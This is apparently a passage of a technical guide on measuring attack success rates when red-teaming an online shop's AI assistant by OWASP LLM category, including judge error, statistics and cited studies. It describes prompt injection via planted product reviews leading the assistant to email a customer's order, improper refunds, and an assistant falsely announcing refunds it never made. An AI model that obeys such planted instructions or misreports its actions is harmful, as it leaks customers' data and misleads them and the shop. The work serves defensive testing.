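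The test for misinformation is mainly an accuracy check, because most wrong answers don't involve an attacker. The team asks ordinary questions with known answers and reports the share that the assistant gets wrong. Deliberate attempts to obtain a false promise also belong in the replay set, since a customer might try to hold the shop to what its assistant wrote. The team should report the two rates separately. If the assistant gets four of 200 ordinary questions wrong (2%) and makes a false promise in 16 of 80 hostile attempts (20%), the combined rate of 7% overstates the first problem and understates the second.

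The shop inspects for supply chain risks by listing every outside component, including the rented model, the embedding model and the software libraries, and checking where each came from and whether the installed version matches the one its supplier published. The shop has no right to attack its suppliers. Even if it did, a success rate would mean little, because a compromised library could work for its attacker every time or only on a date the attacker chose.

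Much of data and model poisoning has the same problem. A poisoned model might behave normally until someone enters a particular phrase, and 20 attempts, or even 20,000, would probably never include it. The team can examine who was able to change the training data, but a shop that rents its model will mostly depend on the provider's answers. In this category, the shop can use attempts to test only for false reviews.

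OWASP also released an AI Testing Guide in November 2025. It covers the application, model, data and infrastructure layers, according to Srivastava in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. A test plan made up only of chat messages will barely test the data and infrastructure layers.

A category that the team didn't test must appear in the results as "not tested". If software fills empty cells with zeros, an untested supply chain category would show the same 0% as a category in which 200 attempts failed, and a manager would reasonably read both as good news. OWASP advises reporting untested categories explicitly, on the principle that "coverage gaps are findings". Partial coverage needs the same treatment. If the team tested false reviews but learned nothing about the model's training data, the entry for LLM05:2026 should give the attack success rate for the reviews and mark the rest as untested.

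### When one event fits two categories

Suppose a customer asks about a kettle, and instructions planted in a product review make the assistant look up her order and email it, including her address, to the reviewer. This is prompt injection, because the model followed an attacker's instructions. It is also sensitive information disclosure, because a stranger received her address, and excessive agency, because the assistant shouldn't be able to email strangers.

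The categories overlap because the OWASP list contains different kinds of thing, so better definitions wouldn't separate them. Prompt injection is a means of attack, disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a design fault. OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency includes a case very like the shop's, in which a malicious email makes a personal assistant search the user's inbox and forward sensitive information. The attack begins with an injection and ends with a disclosure, but the remedies OWASP lists all restrict the mail tool, by removing its ability to send mail, giving it read-only access, or requiring the user to press "send".

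Sorting attacks by cause helps defenders see what to repair. If ten successful attacks all depend on the unrestricted email tool, they appear together, and one repair should stop them all. But the team can't know the cause until it has investigated, and people may disagree about which of several faults was the cause. A more serious problem is that failed attempts have no cause, so the team has nowhere to put them when it calculates a success rate.

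Sorting by consequence avoids that problem because testers know what outcome they want before they start. A failed attempt to read someone's order still counts as an attempt at disclosure. The results also make sense to a manager, who cares more about leaked orders than about how the leak worked. However, one flaw can then appear in several categories, and prompt injection nearly disappears as a category because attackers rarely inject instructions for their own sake.

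Whether testers sort attempts by means of attack or by consequence can change the figures considerably. Suppose they run 100 attempts with planted reviews. In 40 they try to obtain another customer's order and succeed eight times. In the other 60 they try to cause an improper refund and succeed three times. The success rate is 11% for prompt injection if they sort by means of attack, but 20% for disclosure and 5% for excessive agency if they sort by consequence. A team that counts every attempt under both its means and its consequence will report 22 successes in 200 attempts, although it ran only 100.

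A workable rule is to sort tests by consequence and findings by cause:

1. Each goal gets one category before anyone runs an attack on it, and every attempt at that goal counts towards that category alone.
2. After the team has analysed a finding, it gives the finding a primary category according to its cause.
3. The finding also gets secondary tags for any other categories involved.

The code word fits this rule because it is the only goal whose intended result is the injection itself. The log should also store the entry point and attack class for every attempt, so that the team can calculate how often planted reviews succeed across all goals without changing any attempt's category.

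An attempt sometimes succeeds at something other than its goal. Suppose a tester tries to get an improper refund, and the assistant refuses but reveals another customer's order. The attempt still counts as a failure for the refund goal. Moving it to the disclosure category would inflate that category's success rate, because the attempt would be added only because it had succeeded. The team records the leak as a finding, and the attackers can write a new attack to measure it properly. The leak also breaks the shop's exit criterion that no attempt reads another customer's order, because that criterion covers every attempt, whatever its goal.

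To find the primary cause, the team can ask which change would have prevented the harm even if the model had been fooled. For the emailed order, the email tool could have refused any address except the customer's own, so the primary category is LLM03:2026, with LLM01:2026 and LLM02:2026 as tags. Sometimes no such change exists. If a review persuades the assistant to misstate the return period, ordinary code can't easily catch the mistake, so prompt injection is the better primary category. If either of two changes would have worked, the team can choose the one closest to the harm. Other rules are defensible, but the team has to use the same one in every round.

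Under this rule, the table of tests and the table of findings won't match. Disclosure might have a 20% success rate and no findings, because the team traced every leak to a tool with too much access. Readers will think this is an error unless the final report explains it next to the tables.

### Keeping records when the OWASP list changes

Most category numbers changed in the 2026 edition. A chart that combines "LLM06" results from before and after the change would compare improper refunds (excessive agency) with model bills (unbounded consumption).

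Each record should therefore contain the code, the edition and the category's full name. Although the code and edition already identify the category, the name lets a later reader notice and correct a miscopied code.

Converting old results takes more than renumbering the categories, because OWASP also changed what several of them cover. The last column of this table follows from the scope changes that Invicti describes.

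| 2025 | 2026 | Change in scope | Can an old series continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | LLM01 | Adds instructions in images, audio and video, and in memory that lasts between sessions | Yes, for attacks in text |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | LLM02 | No change reported | Yes |
| LLM03 Supply chain | LLM04 | Includes misplaced trust in models and other files | Item by item |
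| LLM04 Data and model poisoning | LLM05 | Takes in tampering with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model | Yes, for planted documents |
| LLM05 Improper output handling | LLM10 | Explicitly covers command-line terminals and programs that fetch images automatically | For destinations tested before |
| LLM06 Excessive agency | LLM03 | Refers to the separate agentic list where the model is an actor | Yes |
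| LLM07 System prompt leakage | LLM08, as Hidden context exposure | Adds tool descriptions, retrieved policies and other hidden material | For the system prompt only |
| LLM08 Vector and embedding weaknesses | LLM09 | None | Yes |
| LLM09 Misinformation | LLM07 | Adds wrong answers that trigger actions | For answers shown to people |
| LLM10 Unbounded consumption | LLM06 | Puts more weight on costs that an attacker can impose cheaply | Yes, if the old tests measured cost |

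System prompt leakage shows how widening a category's scope can distort a series of attack success rates. Suppose the shop made 200 attempts to extract its system prompt under the 2025 list, and 20 succeeded (10%). Under the 2026 list, it repeats them with the same result and adds 200 attempts to extract the tool descriptions, of which 60 succeed. The category's rate doubles to 20% (80 of 400), although the application is exactly as leaky as before.

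The team should give every goal a permanent identifier and store results under it, using the OWASP category as a label that can change when OWASP publishes a new list. "Obtain the refund rules in the system prompt" means the same thing in both editions, so its series of results continues at 10%. If a new edition appears between rounds, the shop should finish the exercise with the old one and convert the results afterwards.

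### Why the ranking is a poor guide to priorities

A category's rank on the OWASP list may be a poor guide to how many attacks it should get, because the ranking mostly reflects practitioners' opinions. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project leaders gave the practitioners' vote three quarters of the weight because the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of incidents could otherwise override practitioners' judgement. Incident data got the remaining quarter, which the leaders considered enough to move a category by a tier where opinion and evidence were far apart.

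The vote and the incidents agreed closely on some risks. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in an announcement by OWASP (2026), named excessive agency as the risk where the two agreed most clearly. Invicti names excessive agency as that risk in one passage and sensitive information disclosure in another. Agreement between the vote and the incidents makes it more likely that a risk is common across the industry, but it doesn't show that the risk is large in a particular organization.

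A rank also doesn't show how far apart the categories are, and the number of recorded incidents doesn't measure the damage they caused. Suppose the shop weighted its results by rank, multiplying the success rate for LLM01:2026 by ten and the rate for LLM10:2026 by one. A version of the assistant that wrote the harmless code word in 20% of attempts would score 200, while a version that ran an attacker's script on the admin page in 5% of attempts would score 5. The first version would look worse, though almost any shop would rather launch it than the second.

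The shop instead divides its 40 attacks according to what its own assistant can do. Ten involve improper refunds, eight involve other customers' orders, and six involve the code word. There are four each for the return period and the image that sends data, three each for the false recall and the refund rules, and two for the kettle review in the wrong search. A recipe site with no customer accounts would need to divide its attacks very differently.

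### Designing the replay set

Each attack in the replay set needs enough detail for someone else to run it a year later. Its record contains the exact text or document, the goal, the entry point, the account, the success condition and the way to restore the data afterwards. For an attack through a review, it also contains the question that the unsuspecting customer asks. The script should send everything through the application, as a browser would, because sending it straight to the model would bypass the filters and the results wouldn't apply to the product customers use.

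Near-copies are a common problem because testing tools can produce dozens of versions of one attack by changing words, spelling or formatting. If 15 of the 40 attacks are versions of the same false claim, the overall rate will depend heavily on that claim, and a single filter rule could make the application look much safer. One or two versions are enough for the replay set, and the attackers can try the others in their fresh attacks.

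Conversations with several messages belong in the test set too. OWASP warns that resistance to a single message doesn't predict how an application will behave over a long conversation, and recommends running the two kinds of test separately. A fixed script sends the fourth message whatever the assistant said after the third, so if a new version of the assistant asks an unexpected question, the rest of the script may no longer make sense. This makes a low success rate on scripted conversations weaker evidence that the application is resistant, and people need to try similar conversations by hand.

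The team should also avoid building the set from attacks that have just succeeded. Suppose it tries 100 attacks once each, and each has a 20% chance of working. About 20 will succeed. If the team repeats only those in the next round, about four will work, and the success rate will appear to fall from 100% to 20% even though the application hasn't changed. The shop avoids this by choosing its 40 attacks before round 1 and keeping all of them in every round.

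Finally, the shop holds back ten of the 40 attacks. Defenders see evidence from the other 30 when they repair a finding, but never see the wording of these ten. The held-back group contains three refund attacks, two attacks on customers' orders and one for every other goal except the kettle review. Choosing ten attacks at random could leave out refunds.

Suppose both groups succeed in 20% of attempts in round 1. In round 2, the 30 attacks that the defenders could study succeed in 2% of attempts, while the ten held-back attacks succeed in 15%. This difference suggests that the defenders mostly blocked particular wordings and left the underlying faults in place. The combined rate hides it, falling from 20% to about 5% over all 800 attempts. With only ten held-back attacks, though, a small gap between the groups could easily be chance.

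If a held-back attack uncovers a serious fault, the shop has to tell its defenders. Usually the attackers can describe the fault ("the order lookup doesn't check who owns the order") without showing the attack. If the defenders need to see the whole conversation, the attack stops counting as held back, and the shop logs the date.

### Human and automated attackers

People can write attacks one at a time or use programs that produce and test hundreds of variations. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) has the largest comparison of the two methods among the sources here. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. The data come from Crucible, a free website run by the security company Dreadnode. Its challenges resemble "capture the flag" contests, in which players try to make a protected system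 reveal a hidden string.

The reported success rates are 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. Each rate is calculated over pairs of one user and one challenge, and a pair counts as a success if the user ever solved the challenge, however many tries it took. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. The published rates are therefore closer to this exercise's per-goal rate than to its per-attempt rate, except that each user chose when to stop.

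Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual ones averaged eight. If every attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, eight attempts would produce at least one success about 15% of the time, and 472 would almost always produce one. Real attempts aren't independent, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 28.14% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest. Still, the difference in the number of attempts could explain the whole gap between automated and manual sessions, even if the programs' individual attempts were no better than the people's.

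The users also chose their own methods. Someone who writes a program to attack a challenge is probably more skilled and more determined than someone who types three messages and leaves, and the comparison includes both kinds of user. Users may turn to automation only after a challenge proves hard, which would lower the automated success rate. The data can't separate these effects.

Nobody asked the users whether they had automated their attacks, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a statistical classifier and two language models for less obvious cases. One model labelled 580 sessions as automated and the other 881. The researchers acknowledge that their method probably counts some manual sessions as automated. Automated sessions were also longer, as expected when the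 number of requests helped determine the label.

The "automated" figure covers only 347 combinations of user and challenge. Users succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 that relied entirely on automation and 63.1% of the 187 that combined automated and manual sessions. People may have combined methods on the challenges that gave them most trouble, so this gap doesn't show that human involvement made the programs worse. Results for single challenges are even less reliable. On one of the most popular, manual users did slightly better, at 33% against 27%, but only about 2% of its 831 users had automated anything. Some challenges also switched to a different model during the study.

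Two of the paper's examples show the strengths of automated and manual attacks. In one challenge, a chatbot had access to a database with a forbidden table. An automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt by misspelling the table's name. Few people would have continued that long. In another challenge, a person obtained the hidden string in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a guessing game. Mulla and colleagues suggest having people find promising ideas and programs explore variations on them, which seems sensible, though their data doesn't prove that it works best.

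The shop should be cautious about applying the results to its own assistant. Crucible's players attacked through the chat or a programming interface and learned at once whether they had succeeded. A program can improve quickly with such feedback, but someone who plants a product review may never find out what the assistant did with it. Crucible also had nothing like the shop's refund rules, where an attacker needs to understand the business to recognise an opportunity.

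For each round's fresh attacks, the shop has one attacker work mainly by hand and the other use a program to vary the most promising ideas. The log records who or what wrote each attack and how many wordings they tried before choosing it. An attack a person found on the third try is more worrying than one a program found on the 3,000th, even if both succeed in four of 20 attempts. The testers should also record whether the live site's request limits were switched on. A program that needs 3,000 tries is a much smaller threat if the shop blocks an account after 60 messages an hour, unless the attacker can open new accounts for free.

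## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Any mistake the judge makes carries over into the attack success rate. The best judge is usually the one that checks most directly whether the harm occurred, and the wording of a chat reply can be poor evidence of that.

### Why "I have issued the refund" is not a refund

Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts to get a refund that the shop's rules forbid. In nine of them, the assistant replies that it has issued the refund. A judge that reads only the replies would report a success rate of 45%.

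The payment company's test records show three refunds, so the true rate is 15%. Two of the three came with a reply announcing the refund. The third came with a refusal, because the output filter replaced the assistant's reply after the server had paid. In the other seven conversations that announced a refund, no money moved. Either the model never called the refund tool, or it called the tool, the server refused, and the model told the customer that the refund had gone through.

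The team still records the seven false announcements as a finding under misinformation, because real customers would expect their money.

Checking the records takes some care too. If refunds take a minute to appear, a script that checks after five seconds will miss them. A script that checks only for refunds will also miss a voucher for the same amount that the assistant emailed.

### Kinds of judge

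The table starts with the judges that observe harm most directly. It omits supply chain (LLM04:2026) because the shop inspects it instead of attacking it.

| Judge | What it checks in the shop | 2026 categories it suits | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed record or executed tool call | Payment records, sent email, the search log, the model bill | LLM03 Excessive agency, LLM06 Unbounded consumption, LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | Misses a change that nobody thought to look for |
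| Canary in the reply or outgoing traffic | The delivered reply, the test inbox, requests to the testers' server | LLM01 Prompt injection (the code word), LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure, LLM08 Hidden context exposure, LLM10 Improper output handling (images) | Misses information that the model rewords |
| Script running in a test browser | Whether a harmless test script runs on the chat page or admin page | LLM10 Improper output handling | Misses a script that runs only on a page the test didn't open |
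| Pattern matching on text | Set phrases, such as "60 days" in an answer about returns | LLM07 Misinformation, if the wrong answer has a predictable form | Counts refusals that repeat the phrase |
| Language model | Whether the reply meets a written success condition | LLM05 Data and model poisoning (false reviews), LLM07, LLM08 (reworded rules) | Misreads ambiguous replies |
| Person | The whole conversation and its log | Unclear cases in any category | Gets tired, or disagrees with the next person |

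Logs of the model's tool calls are the only good evidence of excessive agency. In *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Jannawar (2026) built a testing tool around the OWASP list. The tool covered excessive agency only indirectly, because it sent prompts and read replies rather than logging what the model did.

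The thesis also planted ten canaries in restricted documents and recovered four through the chat. A canary catches only exact copying, so it helps to choose text the model would naturally repeat. In a planted order, an invented street name will probably work better than a random code in a field that customers never ask about.

A script in a model's reply doesn't prove harm, since the page may display it as ordinary text. The testers therefore use a script that only leaves a unique mark, and an automated browser opens the page to check for the mark. The browser has to open the admin page as well as the chat, because the script ran on the admin page in Nastaj's logistics case.

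Pattern matching takes little effort but is often wrong. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, describes a tool that reported many successful jailbreaks. When the researchers read the replies, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, which the paper calls a predictable result of such scoring. Pattern matching can also miss a successful attack when a reply begins with a polite refusal and then leaks the information.

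A language model can judge both kinds of reply if its instructions state the exact success condition. It should also see the tool log, or it will mistake the false refund announcements for real refunds. The judge reads text an attacker wrote, so an injection aimed at the assistant could affect the judge too.

People are the usual reference for checking the other judges. Most practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) trusted human judgement more than automated scoring, but the study found no agreed standards for choosing the human judges. People also disagree with each other. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of AI agents, two people labelled the same 200 items and agreed on only 88.5% of them, so no judge could match both perfectly.

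### Partial successes, blocked attempts and errors

Some attempts neither clearly succeed nor clearly fail, and the team needs a rule for them before the round starts.

| Outcome | Example | Success? | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | The canary from a stranger's order reaches the tester's browser | Yes | Yes |
| Partial success | The assistant reveals one refund rule when the condition requires three | No, but report it separately | Yes |
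| Blocked attempt | The output filter removes the order before the reply leaves the server | No | Yes |
| Application error or timeout | The chat hangs after a long message | Only if the records show the harm | Yes |
| Test failure | The testers' own network drops before the message arrives | No | No, run it again |

A partial success meets only part of the success condition. The shop's condition for the refund rules was that the reply states "several" of them. Two scorers could easily disagree about what "several" means, so the team changes it to three. A partial result that would be harmful in itself should be a separate goal with its own attempts.

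Attempts blocked by a defence have to stay in the denominator of the attack success rate. If the input filter stops 60 of 100 attempts and 10 of the other 40 succeed, the rate is 10%. Leaving out the blocked attempts would raise it to 25%, and improving the filter might then not change the rate.

OWASP defines a separate detection rate, the share of hostile inputs that the defences correctly flag. The team can't subtract this from 100% to get the success rate, since a filter may flag a message but still let it through, and many unflagged attacks fail because the model doesn't follow them.

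When an attempt times out, the judge has to check the records before anyone discards it, because a refund may have gone through even though the reply never arrived. Discarding timeouts can also bias the success rate. If an attack makes the chat hang in eight of 20 attempts and succeeds in four of the others, its success rate is 20%, but dropping the hangs would raise that to 33%. The hang may well be a finding under OWASP's unbounded consumption category. Only faults in the testing equipment justify a rerun, and the report should say how many faults occurred.

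Attempts that couldn't apply to the application don't belong in the denominator either. Jannawar's basic test application had no retrieval store, but 82 of the 279 prompts were attacks on one. The thesis counts 111 replies as successful attacks and reports them both as 39.8% of all 279 prompts and as 56.3% of the 197 that applied. The judge labelled two of those replies only "possible", although the thesis says elsewhere that its main rate excludes such replies.

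### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can make two kinds of error: missing a real success or counting a failure as a success. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In the refund example, the judge that read only the replies caught two of the three real refunds, a TPR of 67%. It also counted seven of the 17 failures as successes, an FPR of 41%.

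Let *a* be the true rate, meaning the share of attempts that really succeed. The judge counts a fraction TPR of these. The remaining share, 1 − *a*, are failures, and the judge wrongly counts a fraction FPR of them. Adding the two gives the rate that the team should expect to measure:

expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

For the refunds, this is 0.67 × 0.15 + 0.41 × 0.85, or about 0.45, which matches the 45% from the replies.

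A judge's overall accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, doesn't determine how far off the measured attack success rate will be. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) gives an example with two systems that attackers actually break in 50% of attempts. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge correctly flags 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. A reader would conclude that the second system was safer, although the measured rates differ only because of the judge's mistakes.

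The example is hypothetical, but real judges do behave differently on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe replies for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake on other models. The shop could have the same problem after a single round of fixes. If the defenders rewrite the system prompt so that refusals explain the refund policy at length, the judge may start to mistake refusals for leaked rules.

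Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate from the measured one:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.15, a measured attack success rate of 30% in round 1 corresponds to a true rate of (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 20%. A measured rate of 16% in round 2 corresponds to a true rate of 0.01 / 0.75, or about 1%. The uncorrected figures understate the effect of the fixes, because the measured rate roughly halved while the true rate fell by more than 90%.

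False positives distort the results most when the defences are good, because nearly every attempt fails and the judge could count any of those failures as a success. With this judge and a true rate of 20%, 1,000 attempts would produce 180 correctly counted successes and 120 false ones. With a true rate of 1%, they would produce nine correctly counted successes and about 149 false ones, so only about 6% of the reported successes would be real. Even if the application blocked every attack, the measured rate would be about 15%, so the shop could never meet its 5% exit criterion. *Agentic Security* puts typical pattern-matching scorers at a TPR of roughly 0.9 and an FPR of roughly 0.3, which would produce even more false successes.

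The corrected rate is uncertain because the TPR and FPR are themselves estimates. Suppose the judge miscounted 15 of 100 hand-labelled failures as successes, giving an FPR of 15%. The real FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%. At 9%, a measured rate of 16% means a true rate of almost 9%. At 23%, the formula gives a negative number, which means the true rate is close to zero. The corrected rate of "about 1%" could therefore be anywhere between zero and 9%. The uncertainty grows as the TPR and FPR get closer to each other, and if they are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about whether attacks succeeded.

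Removing false positives is often better than correcting for them. If a person reads every attempt that the judge counted as a success, the only remaining errors are the judge's misses and that person's own mistakes. In the example with a true rate of 1%, this means reading about 158 of 1,000 conversations. This review matters even more when each goal is attempted repeatedly, because one false positive can make the goal look reached.

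### How reliable judges have been in practice

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight judges from published research on the same model responses. One of the researchers also labelled 1,040 of these responses by hand, all produced by one automated attack on two open models, and found 48 successes (4.6%). The rates below are calculated from the paper's counts of misses and false alarms for four of the judges.

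| Judge | Successes found, of 48 (TPR) | False alarms, of 992 failures (FPR) | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 (85%) | 27 (2.7%) | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 45 (94%) | 20 (2.0%) | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 (56%) | 6 (0.6%) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 (27%) | 45 (4.5%) | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's measured success rate was the closest to the human figure because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, but it found barely a quarter of the successes. Many of the false alarms were refusals to help with bombs or weapons. Percentage agreement is a poor measure when successes are rare: OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 92% of responses, but a judge that never counted a success would have agreed on 95%.

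The choice of judge could also reverse a comparison. The human labels showed little difference between the two models (4.2% and 5.0%), but the HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. When a language model scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. A language model that had written criteria and gave a yes-or-no verdict matched the human labels most closely. These results depend on one person's labels and two old models, and they concern harmful text rather than leaked orders.

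*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they performed close to random chance. One of the four was Llama Guard 3, which did well in Wan and colleagues' test. Much of the gap is probably due to the different responses the two studies used. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. In Wan and colleagues' sample, all eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses. Automated judges seem to recognise plain refusals well but judge the remaining responses poorly.

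Those hard cases still affect the results. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after correction for false positives. The attack tried many variations of a prompt, which gave the judge many chances to produce a false positive. Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

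Judges that read logs of actions may do better. In *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, a language model used evidence of what the agent had done to judge whether an attack had worked. People who couldn't see its verdicts checked 100 cases and agreed with it on 96. In the other four, the model had counted a failed attack as a success. *TAMAS* (2025), which tests groups of cooperating agents, compared its judge with 140 hand-labelled logs using the F1 score, which combines the share of real successes found with the share of counted successes that were real. The judge's average score was 89%, but it scored 100% for prompt injection and 75% for agents that contradict one another.

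Jannawar's thesis is the closest study to the shop's exercise because it sorts attacks by OWASP category. It covers six categories from the 2025 list. It tests five with the 279 prompts and the sixth, unbounded consumption, with a separate test of request limits. GPT-4o judged whether the attacks succeeded, and human reviewers agreed with 86 of 91 sampled verdicts (94.5%).

That figure is encouraging but rather weak evidence. The sample contained only 40 replies that the judge labelled as failures, too few to measure rare misses, and the thesis doesn't break the agreement down by category. It claims that the judge never confused a success with a failure, yet its tables list two replies that the judge called successes and the human reviewer called failures. One chapter says two outside security professionals did the labelling, and another says the researcher did. Jannawar also built the applications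 under test. The shop could sensibly copy the method, but it shouldn't assume that its own judge will be right 94.5% of the time.

### Checking a judge by hand

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each system and attack method. For an exercise in rounds, that means checking the judge on a new sample from each category in each round, because every set of fixes changes how the application replies.

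1. Write the success condition for each goal, with examples of replies just on either side of the line. Wan and colleagues suggest stating whether obeying the attacker is enough or whether the output must be able to cause harm.
2. For each category, draw attempts at random from those the judge counted as successes and, separately, from those it counted as failures. Include every attack class.
3. Have two people label the sample independently, using the full log but without seeing the judge's verdict or the round.
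4. Settle their disagreements with a third person, and record how often they disagreed.
5. Calculate the TPR and FPR for each category, scaling the sample up to the whole round.
6. If the judge does badly in a category, repair it and score all the stored conversations again, or have people read that category in full.

The scaling in step 5 is easy to forget, and leaving it out can make the TPR and FPR badly wrong. Suppose a larger company makes 800 attempts in one category, and its judge labels 120 as successes and 680 as failures. People label 60 of each. They confirm 48 of the 60 successes and find three real successes among the 60 failures. Scaling these results up gives 96 real successes among the 120 and 34 among the 680, or 130 in total. The true rate is about 16%, the TPR is 96 out of 130 (74%), and the FPR is 24 out of 670 (about 4%). Without scaling, the sample would give a TPR of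 94% and an FPR of 17%.

The estimate of misses is still imprecise, because three in 60 is compatible with anything from about 12 to 93 missed successes among the 680. If the company can label more attempts, it should choose them from those the judge counted as failures.

The shop can avoid most of this work because only ten of its 40 replay attacks need someone to interpret a reply. Four of these concern the return period, three the false recall and three the refund rules. At 20 attempts each, they produce 200 conversations per round, which take a little over three hours to read at a minute each. The scorer can label all of them, with a second person checking a sample, and use the language model only to sort the hundreds of wordings that the attackers try while developing fresh attacks.

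## Calculating the attack success rate of each category

After the judge has marked every attempt as a success or a failure, the team has to choose the numerator and denominator of the attack success rate (ASR). OWASP's red-teaming guide defines the ASR as the percentage of adversarial inputs that exploit a vulnerability or produce unwanted behaviour. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published ASRs usually give the share of goals reached, and that researchers differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. Allowing more tries makes it easier to get a higher rate.

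OWASP's guide calls for statistically rigorous testing because model outputs are probabilistic. It leaves advice on interpreting its metrics to a later edition, so a team has to choose its own statistical methods.

### Attempts and goals

The shop calculates two rates:

per-attempt ASR = successful attempts / all attempts

per-goal ASR at *k* = goals reached at least once in *k* attempts / all goals tried

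Unequal numbers of attempts distort the per-attempt ASR. Suppose testers run 100 attempts at an easy goal and succeed 90 times, but give up on a harder goal after ten failures. The per-attempt ASR is 90 out of 110, or 82%, while the average of the two goals' rates (90% and 0%) is 45%. If every goal gets the same number of attempts, the two calculations give the same result.

The *k* attempts can be repeated runs of one attack or runs of several different attacks on the same goal, and the final report should state which. Chouldechova and colleagues found researchers using "Top-1" both for the share of goals that at least one attack reaches and for the success rate of the single best attack. If ten attacks each reach a different one of ten goals, the first rate is 100% and the second is 10%.

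### What repetition does to the rate

Take a single goal, and let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 98% in 392.

The last number comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta, and 31% for a rival method. The rival method spent 500 steps refining a string of characters to add to each harmful request, then took one response from the model. Huang and colleagues kept each request unchanged and varied the sampling settings. They collected eight responses under each of 49 settings,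 and a scoring program picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. In the shop's terms, 89% is roughly a per-goal ASR at 392 and 31% is a per-goal ASR at 1. Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but we can't tell from these figures.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. The added randomness gave a small chance of success to many requests that had almost never worked, and a small chance was enough over 49 tries.

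They also sent 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues (2024), the best method reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison between the two studies is rough because their judges differed. Llama 2 is also an old model, and the shop's customers can't change the temperature. But repeating a request can still raise the chance of at least one success on any assistant with some randomness in its replies. Before crediting a clever attack with a high per-goal rate, the team should therefore check what the plain request achieves in the same number of tries.

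The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, measured how repeated attempts affect the attack success rate against a model with tools. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a free set of simulated settings such as an office and a bank. While working on an ordinary task, the model comes across planted instructions to do something else. CAISI chose five such instructions, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files and then demanding a ransom. The average attack success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

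Developers have begun to publish attack success rates by number of attempts in system cards, which report their tests of a model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for 1, 10 and 100 attempts from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken at least once. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the single-attempt rate, as if every goal were equally easy.

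| Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Equal odds would give | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five planted tasks | 57% | 80% at 25 | Almost 100% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 | 38%, 99% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a later Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 63% at 10 (81 of 129 scenarios) | 98% | Anthropic |
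| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 33% at 200 (13 of 40 scenarios) | 67% | Anthropic |

Both Claude models in Anthropic's rows ran with extended reasoning and without extra safeguards. The attackers in those tests did not always repeat one fixed attack, so the formula is only a point of comparison.

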